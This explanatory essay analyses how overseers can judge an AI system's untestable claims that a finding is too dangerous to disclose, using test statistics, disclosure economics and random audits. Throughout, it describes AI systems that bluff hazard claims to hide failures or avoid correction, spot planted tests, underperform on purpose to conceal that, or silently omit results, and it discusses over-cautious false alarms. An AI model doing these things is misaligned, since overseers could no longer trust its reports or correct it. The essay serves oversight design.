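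Weidener and colleagues' sets of three are a good model for the problems, since changing only the dangerous part keeps a system from passing by reacting to the style of the question. They also found that, on a sample of 36 requests, rewording the general instructions changed the refusal rates of non-Anthropic models by 27 to 87 percentage points. So the overseer should test the system with the same instructions it had when it found result 412.

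Establishing a low false-alarm rate requires testing many harmless findings. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* harmless findings is (1 − *f*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *f* is about 3 ÷ *n*, so at 95% confidence, seeing no false alarms in 30 findings rules out rates above roughly 10%, and seeing none in 300 rules out rates above roughly 1%. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening program for genome designs refused none of 288 legitimate plans, but the upper limit on its false-alarm rate was 1.03%, just above a 1% target. That limit assumes the plans were independent, and they were variations on fixed templates, which are weaker evidence than unrelated plans, just as running 30 problems ten times each is weaker evidence than running 300 different ones.

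The estimate can go badly wrong if the system recognises the planted problems. Let *r* be the share it recognises, *g* its false-alarm rate on those, and *f* its rate on findings it takes to be real. Then

measured rate = *r* × *g* + (1 − *r*) × *f*

Suppose the system recognises 75% of the planted problems as planted and calls only 2% of those dangerous, but raises false alarms on 40% of the findings it takes to be real. The overseer measures a false-alarm rate of 11.5%, less than a third of the rate on findings the system takes to be real. If the overseer knew that the system recognised 75%, they could work out that this rate was at most 46%. If the system might recognise 95%, the measurement sets no upper limit. Even a test with no false alarms gives only a loose limit. If the system recognises 90% of the planted problems, 300 findings without an alarm rule out only rates above about 10%.

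This doesn't require a dishonest system. A system that suspects a test may take more care, or it may give extra warnings to seem responsible, which would make the measured rate too high. The overseer can estimate *r* by asking the system to pick out the planted problems from a mix of planted and real ones. A good score shows that the test is compromised, but a poor score is weaker evidence that the test is sound, because a system that wanted to keep its advantage could guess badly on purpose.

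A test with planted problems is much better at measuring judgment than honesty. A system that would lie about only one result in 412, because that result threatened its plans, could answer every planted problem truthfully and have an excellent record. Navaie's lottery partly solves this if it is used to pick some of the system's real warnings for private review, because real results have none of the signs that reveal a planted problem.

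## How far an overseer should believe a claim that cannot be tested

Suppose the overseer has a good estimate of the system's false-alarm rate, but nobody has read result 412. The overseer still has to decide how likely the result is to be dangerous.

People tend to answer in one of three ways. Some would give an untestable claim little or no credence. Others would disregard the lack of a test and judge the claim by how often such findings are dangerous and how reliable the claimant is. Still others would ask whether the claimant turned down a safe test.

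### Giving untestable claims little credence

Someone who claims that a finding is too dangerous to disclose can't expect an overseer to believe it just because nobody can disprove it. Bertrand Russell illustrated this mistake by imagining a claim that a china teapot, too small for any telescope to see, orbits the sun between Earth and Mars. Nobody could disprove the claim, but he would be talking nonsense if he demanded belief for that reason.

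But the teapot is improbable because nobody is likely to have put one there. Other untestable claims are believable. Nobody will ever find out whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs on his head when he died, but the sensible credence that he did is about 50%.

Giving little credence to every untestable claim is also inconsistent. If no check could change the overseer's credence that result 412 is dangerous, none could change their credence that it isn't, so both claims are untestable. Their probabilities must add up to 100%, so the overseer can't give little credence to both.

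A better argument for this position is that claimants have an easy way to hide things if they know people will believe warnings nobody can check. The more often they use it, the less reliable such warnings become. This is a good reason not to believe these warnings automatically, although it doesn't show that any particular one is false.

### Relying on base rates and the claimant's record

Suppose a man who works at a bank tells his sister to move her savings elsewhere, and says he isn't allowed to explain why. She can't test the warning, but she knows that banks seldom fail and that her brother doesn't scare easily, and she can weigh one against the other. It would be odd to ignore him just because he has to keep his reasons confidential.

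An overseer can treat a claim that a finding is too dangerous to disclose as testimony. If true and false claims of this kind are equally likely to be untestable, the lack of a test is not evidence for or against the claim. How far the overseer should believe it then depends on how common dangerous findings are and how well the claimant recognises them.

This is right, but it leaves out why there is no test. The sister could ask whether her brother has moved his own savings. She would learn very little about the bank from his answer that she hadn't already learned from his warning. If he refuses to answer, she should trust the warning less than if she had never thought of the question.

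### Asking whether the claimant refused a safe test

On the remaining position, an overseer should count it against a claimant if they refused an offer of a safe test, but not if no safe test exists, since an honest claimant can't help that.

This position separates honest claimants from bluffers better than the other two, but it is harder to apply because the overseer and the claimant may disagree about whether a test is safe. A claimant can also avoid having to refuse a test by making sure that none is available, either by keeping the claim vague or by deleting its working.

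The arithmetic is the same as for base rates and reliability. A refusal is one more observation, with its own likelihood ratio.

### An invented example

Every number in this example is invented. An AI system produces ten million findings, of which one in 1,000 is dangerous. It makes a hazard claim about 90% of the dangerous findings and 1% of the harmless ones.

1. There are 10,000 dangerous findings, and the system flags 9,000 of them.
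2. There are 9,990,000 harmless findings, and the system flags 99,900 of them.
3. Of the 108,900 hazard claims, 9,000 are true, which is 8.3%.

The system's warning is strong evidence because it is 90 times as likely if the finding is dangerous as if it is harmless. It raises the overseer's credence that the finding is dangerous from 0.1% to 8.3%, which is still low because harmless findings are so much more common. If no safe test exists for any of these claims, the credence should stay at 8.3%.

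Now suppose a safe test does exist, and the overseer offers it every time. Claimants accept it in 80% of the cases where the claim is true and 40% of those where it is false. When they accept, true claims pass 95% of the time and false ones 10% of the time. The 108,900 claims then divide up like this:

| Outcome | True claims | False claims | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant refuses the test | 1,800 | 59,940 | 2.9% |
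| Claimant accepts and fails | 360 | 35,964 | 1.0% |
| Claimant accepts and passes | 6,840 | 3,996 | 63.1% |

Likelihood ratios give the same answers. A refusal has a probability of 20% if the claim is true and 60% if it is false, a ratio of one third. Accepting and failing has a probability of 4% (80% × 5%) if the claim is true and 36% (40% × 90%) if it is false, a ratio of one ninth. Accepting and passing has a probability of 76% (80% × 95%) if the claim is true and 4% (40% × 10%) if it is false, a ratio of 19.

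Although the test is a good one, a claim that passes it still has more than a one in three chance of being false, because false claims outnumbered true ones by about 11 to 1 before testing.

### Why a possible rise requires a possible fall

Each of the 108,900 claims falls into exactly one row of the table. About 56.7% of them end in a refusal, 33.4% in a failure and 10.0% in a pass. If the overseer averages the three credences, weighted by how often each outcome happens, the result has to be the credence they started with:

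56.7% × 2.9% + 33.4% × 1.0% + 10.0% × 63.1% ≈ 8.3%

An overseer might generously leave the credence at 8.3% after a refusal but still raise it to 63% after a pass. The average would then be 11.3%, so before offering any test, the overseer would expect to become more confident, whatever the truth was. That is inconsistent, because anyone who expects evidence to leave them at 11.3% on average should already be at 11.3%.

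A claimant who wants credit for passing a test has to accept that failing or refusing it would count against the claim. Claimants sometimes offer a demonstration but add that a failure wouldn't prove anything, because the equipment is unreliable or the method doesn't always work. If a failure is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, then so is a success, and the demonstration provides no evidence about the claim.

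### What a refusal is evidence of

The fall from 8.3% to 2.9% after a refusal depends on why false claimants refuse so often. Some false claims come from systems that sincerely mistake a harmless result for a dangerous one. Such a system believes the same thing as a system that is right, so it should accept the test equally often, 80% of the time in this example. The overall acceptance rate of 40% for false claims would fit a mixture of one-third sincere mistakes and two-thirds bluffs by claimants who accept only 20% of the time.

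If nobody were bluffing, every claimant would accept the test 80% of the time, so a refusal would leave the credence at 8.3%. A pass would still raise it to 46%. A refusal therefore counts against a hazard claim only to the extent that the overseer suspects claimants without a real hazard would avoid the test, whether from dishonesty or for some other reason. Many of the false alarms in the biology tests look more like excessive caution than lying, and an overseer who thinks the same of result 412 should give a refusal less weight.

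The overseer may also be wrong about whether the test is safe. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the test has a flaw the claimant can see, and that any claimant who saw the flaw would refuse 90% of the time. A refusal then lowers the overseer's credence in the claim only to 6.2%. The overseer can ask the claimant to name the flaw and offer the test again once someone has fixed it.

### When buyers take silence as bad news

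Economists have studied a similar problem in markets, where a seller knows more than the buyers and chooses what to tell them. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) uses the example of a man selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples each. The seller can keep quiet or make a vague statement, but he can't lie, because the buyers will count the apples at no cost after the sale.

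If the seller says nothing about how many apples are in the box, buyers should conclude that it is empty. If it held three apples, he could have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", there must be exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven". The seller realises buyers will always assume the worst, so he does best to state the exact number.

Economists call this result unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and who can choose whether to show their grades to employers. If only students above 3.8 do so, the rest have an average of 2.9, and everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would look better by showing their grades. Once they do, the average of those who remain silent drops to 2.45, which gives more students a reason to show theirs.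 This continues until only those at the very bottom have nothing to gain.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, came to the same conclusion about a salesman who can hide facts but can't misreport them. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that any information the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

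An overseer could try the same policy on hazard claims by treating every refusal of a test as an admission that the claim is false. Honest claimants would then have a strong reason to accept, and soon only bluffers would refuse. But Grossman and Milgrom both relied on conditions that hazard claims often fail to meet. The seller must be able to disclose what he knows without burden, and buyers must know that he has the information and be able to check what he says or notice what he leaves out.

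Grossman also gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. A bare hazard claim is much more like this boast than like a statement of how many apples are in a box. The unravelling argument therefore applies to the claimant's decision about a test, which the overseer can observe, and not to the hazard claim itself.

### When disclosure is costly

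In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia showed that unravelling stops short if disclosure has a cost. Smith gives the condition for where it stops. Write *c* for the cost and *T* for the lowest value that anyone discloses. Then

*T* − *c* = the average of all values below *T*

Someone exactly at *T* is indifferent between disclosing, which loses them *c*, and staying silent, which leads others to assume they are average for the silent group. In the grades example, this gives *T* = 2 + 2*c*. If students lose the equivalent of 0.3 grade points by showing their grades, only those above 2.6 do it, and employers assume that a silent student has about 2.3. A student with 2.5 stays silent, because disclosing would leave them with the equivalent of only 2.2. If the loss is a whole grade point or more, nobody discloses.

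*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises Verrecchia's finding that a higher fixed cost raises the threshold for disclosure. Silence is then weaker evidence, because some students who don't disclose their grades have fairly good ones. Verrecchia later found that more precise information lowers the threshold, since withholding it does a firm more damage. Similarly, an overseer can expect more from an honest claimant when the test is cheap and gives a clear answer.

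The main drawback of testing a hazard claim is the risk that the finding leaks. Smith mentions a common criticism of models like Verrecchia's, that the disclosure cost doesn't depend on what the firm is hiding. With hazard claims, the drawback clearly does depend on what is hidden, because a claimant with a lethal finding has much to fear from an insecure test, while a bluffer has nothing to leak.

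If a test is insecure enough, refusing it can even be evidence that the claim is true. Suppose claimants with a real hazard accept such a test only 20% of the time, while the others accept it 40% of the time. A refusal would then raise the overseer's credence in the claim from 8.3% to 10.7%. The overseer shouldn't rely on this, because a bluffer who learned of it would refuse more often. But the overseer also shouldn't conclude that a claimant is bluffing because he refused a risky test.

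### When the claimant may have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts that would move the share price but wouldn't change the company's future earnings. Commercial cost is a poor explanation, because competitors gain nothing from such a forecast. In the model that Smith presents from this work, some managers have no forecast and can't prove it, so investors can't tell them apart from managers who are hiding bad news.

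Suppose one in five of the students has no grades to show, perhaps because the school lost its records, and can't prove the grades are missing. These students are average on the whole, so they raise the average of the silent group. Employers should now assume that a silent student has a grade average of about 2.62, and every student below that can hide among those with no records. If half the students had no records, the figure would rise to 2.83.

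According to Smith, the same reasoning covers managers who have information but no credible way to pass it on. An honest system that has found a new virus may be in this position because it has no safe way to prove what the virus does. A bluffer can pretend to be in it too. The overseer should therefore find out what tests are possible for that kind of finding before drawing any conclusion from the lack of one. An outside expert can help without seeing the result, if the system has at least named the field.

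### What people do in an experiment

People don't apply extreme scepticism as consistently as the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver. The theory predicts full unravelling, in which senders disclose nearly everything, but these senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information.

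How much the senders withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what the senders had left out, both in the beliefs they stated and in the actions they took.

In the example of the students' grades, too little scepticism would reward silence. If employers assumed that every silent student had a 2.8, all students below 2.8 would stay silent. Their real average would be 2.4, so employers would overrate them by 0.4 points on average. An employer who later saw their grades would learn to be more sceptical.

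An overseer seldom gets that kind of feedback about hazard claims, because the findings stay secret. An overseer who trusts refusals too much could do so for years without noticing. But the experiment was an ordinary game with nothing frightening at stake, so it doesn't show how people respond when someone warns of a catastrophe. Some might become too credulous, and others might suspect a trick.

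### A system with something to hide

An AI system that failed to get a result, or would rather people didn't have it, can give a respectable reason for leaving it out by claiming that it is too dangerous to disclose, and a polite overseer won't investigate the claim.

The system can also make a false claim without penalty, whereas Grossman's seller and Milgrom's salesman can't lie. Suppose the company accepts hazard claims without question. If the system starts bluffing and flags 10% of its harmless findings instead of 1%, the share of its claims that are true falls from 8.3% to 0.9%. An overseer who measured the false-alarm rate before the bluffing began would still be using 8.3%. The incentive argument for giving untestable claims little credence is that they may be reasonably reliable at first and become unreliable because people believe them.

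A system with a good record may still bluff when it has something to gain, so the overseer should give less weight to claims that would let the system avoid correction or review.

An overseer can accept a claim about one finding and still scrutinize the system that made the claim. After sealing result 412, the company can ask whether the system solved the problem it was working on, how much computing it used and which tools it ran. Some of this may be sensitive, but the system should have to say which part and why. A system that uses a hazard claim to hide a failure will probably have to hide several of these things too, and the overseer can compare each further refusal with the original claim.

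Who designs the test also matters. Suppose the company will leave a finding sealed only if it is at least 50% likely to be dangerous. A system that designs its own test could pick one that true claims always pass and false claims pass about 9% of the time. In the invented example, 9,000 true claims and about 9,000 false ones would pass. Each would have a 50% chance of being true, just enough to keep the finding sealed. The overseer would have reasoned correctly and still sealed twice as many findings as necessary. If the overseer designed a test that no false claim could pass, only the dangerous findings would stay sealed. The system can object to an unsafe test, but it shouldn't decide how hard the test is to pass.

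### What scepticism does to an honest claimant

All this makes a strict policy attractive, but such a policy also affects honest claimants. If the company counts every untestable hazard claim against the system that made it, an honest system could avoid the penalty in two ways, both harmful.

The claimant could make the claim more credible by adding details. It might first say that the finding concerns encryption, then name the cipher, then identify its weak part. Eventually an expert could work out the rest from these details. The company would then have good evidence of the hazard, but getting that evidence would have spread the hazard.

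The system could instead deliver 411 results and never mention the last one. Scepticism doesn't help against that, because an overseer can't draw a conclusion from an omission they haven't noticed. Milgrom's argument has the same limit, since it requires a buyer who can tell that the salesman is withholding something.

A developer could cause this unintentionally when training an AI system. If the system scores lower whenever it gives a warning that nobody can confirm, it may learn to give fewer warnings, whether or not they are true. Suppose this halves both the true and the false claims in the invented example. The remaining claims are still 8.3% likely to be true, so the overseer sees no decline in quality, but the number of dangerous findings that the system does not report rises from 1,000 to 5,500.

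American aviation regulators had a comparable problem, because pilots are reluctant to report their own mistakes if they could lose their licence for it. Since the 1970s the Federal Aviation Administration has generally waived penalties for pilots who promptly report accidental violations to a confidential programme run by NASA. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A company could do something similar by never penalising a system for a hazard claim, even a mistaken one, while still penalising it for lying or for refusing tests that were clearly safe.

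This wouldn't entirely remove the pressure to disclose. A system with the goal of preventing harm has reason to convince the company of a true warning, and may reveal too much to someone who gives the warning only 3% credence. It has less reason to reveal too much if the company takes sensible precautions even when it doubts a claim.

### Acting on a claim believed at 8%

People often take precautions against dangers they think unlikely. A smoke alarm usually means burnt toast, but it is still worth checking the kitchen. Whether a precaution makes sense depends on how burdensome it is as well as how probable the danger is.

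Write *p* for the credence, *C* for the cost of keeping a harmless finding sealed for some period, and *D* for the harm that sealing it for that period would prevent if it is dangerous. Withholding is worthwhile when

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

At a credence of 8.3%, the harm prevented has to be at least 11.1 times the cost. That multiple rises to about 33 after a refusal and about 100 after a failed test. After a pass, the harm prevented only has to be a little over half the cost.

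Suppose result 412 is worth $10 million if it is harmless, and releasing it would do $20 million of harm if it is dangerous. A month's delay costs $100,000. If the chance that it is dangerous is 8.3%, sealing it for good isn't worthwhile, because losing the full $10 million on a harmless result would be justified only if sealing a dangerous one prevented $111 million of harm. Sealing it for a month has to prevent only $1.1 million, so the delay is well worth it if the company can use that month to prevent half of the $20 million. An overseer can therefore seal the result for a month while thinking that the claim is probably false.

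The company has to use the month, though. If nothing happens, the finding will do the same harm on day 31 as it would have on day 1. The company might look for a suitable reviewer, prepare a safe test or warn the people who would have to fix the problem.

As in Pascal's mugging, a claimant could name a harm so large that it would seem to justify sealing the result permanently, however little the overseer believes the claim. Such a claim is a reason to investigate quickly, and the overseer can keep the result sealed during the investigation without agreeing to seal it permanently.

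The overseer can't decide what to do from a high credence alone either. If a passed test leaves the overseer 63% sure that a method is dangerous, they might still publish it because criminals are already using it and its victims don't know about it.

### What time limits add

When a time limit like Navaie's review date expires, the company has to decide whether to test the finding, have someone review it, renew the seal or release it. Release shouldn't be automatic, because the finding may still be dangerous. But renewal should require a reason that still holds, such as an unfinished repair.

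A refusal can also become more informative over time. Zhu points out in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of slides on Verrecchia's model, that the cost of disclosure may fall over time, and the threshold for disclosing with it. If result 412 breaks the encryption that banks use, a leak would do far less damage once the banks had replaced that encryption. Suppose claimants with a real finding would by then accept a test 95% of the time, while the others still accept 40% of the time. A refusal then would lower the credence from 8.3% to 0.7%.

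Time limits on secrecy reduce what a bluffer can gain, because hiding something for a month is usually worth less than hiding it permanently. They do little against a system that needs only a month, for instance because the company will decide by then whether to use it more widely. The company could postpone that decision until someone has examined the claim.

Grossman's work on guarantees suggests a further condition. It is hard to check how well a car is built, but anyone can see whether it breaks down, so the seller can guarantee it against breakdowns. If he offers less than a full guarantee, buyers should suspect that the car is poor. A hazard claimant could likewise agree at the start to lose something if the sealed finding later proves harmless, such as the right to have its next few claims sealed without a review.

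A guarantee like this suits a claimant who says it is certain of the danger, but it would be unfair to one who says the chance of danger is only 10%. The overseer could instead have the guarantee cover facts the claimant should know for sure, such as whether the result exists and whether the system ran the tests it describes.

### What random audits add

Random audits, like Navaie's lottery for private review, can also discourage bluffing. Suppose a bluff is worth *G* to the system if it escapes an audit and costs *L* if someone catches it, and let *q* be the chance of an audit. If audits always expose a bluff, bluffing stops being worthwhile when

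*q* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

If a system loses nine times as much when a bluff is caught as it gains when one succeeds, the company can deter bluffing by auditing slightly more than 10% of claims. If the loss only equals the gain, the company has to audit more than half. A system that could avoid being corrected through a single successful bluff might value that success so highly that the company would need to audit nearly every such claim. Light random auditing therefore works best against frequent, minor bluffs.

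Deterrence also assumes that the AI system expects audits and cares about what it could lose, which nobody should take for granted. Even if the threat of audits has no effect, the audits give the company a false-alarm rate from real claims, and they may catch a bluff that reveals a more general problem.

When audits do deter bluffing, honest claimants benefit too. Suppose audits stop all the bluffing in the version of the example where two thirds of the false claims are bluffs. The false claims fall from 99,900 to 33,300, while the 9,000 true ones remain. The share of claims that are true rises from 8.3% to 21%, even among claims that nobody audits. An honest system therefore gains credibility without revealing more about its finding.

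The company should also audit some of the system's other work, including records of results it never reported. Otherwise, a system that wanted to avoid audits could withhold results without making a hazard claim. If auditors sometimes find these results, withholding them becomes risky, and the company is closer to Milgrom's buyer, who can tell when something is missing.

Some findings will remain too dangerous or too hard to audit. If the system knows that nobody will ever audit a claim about a new virus, it can bluff about viruses as freely as before. The 21% therefore applies only to claims that had a real chance of being audited. For the rest, the overseer should stay at 8.3%, or go lower if there are signs that the system has shifted its bluffs to claims that nobody audits.
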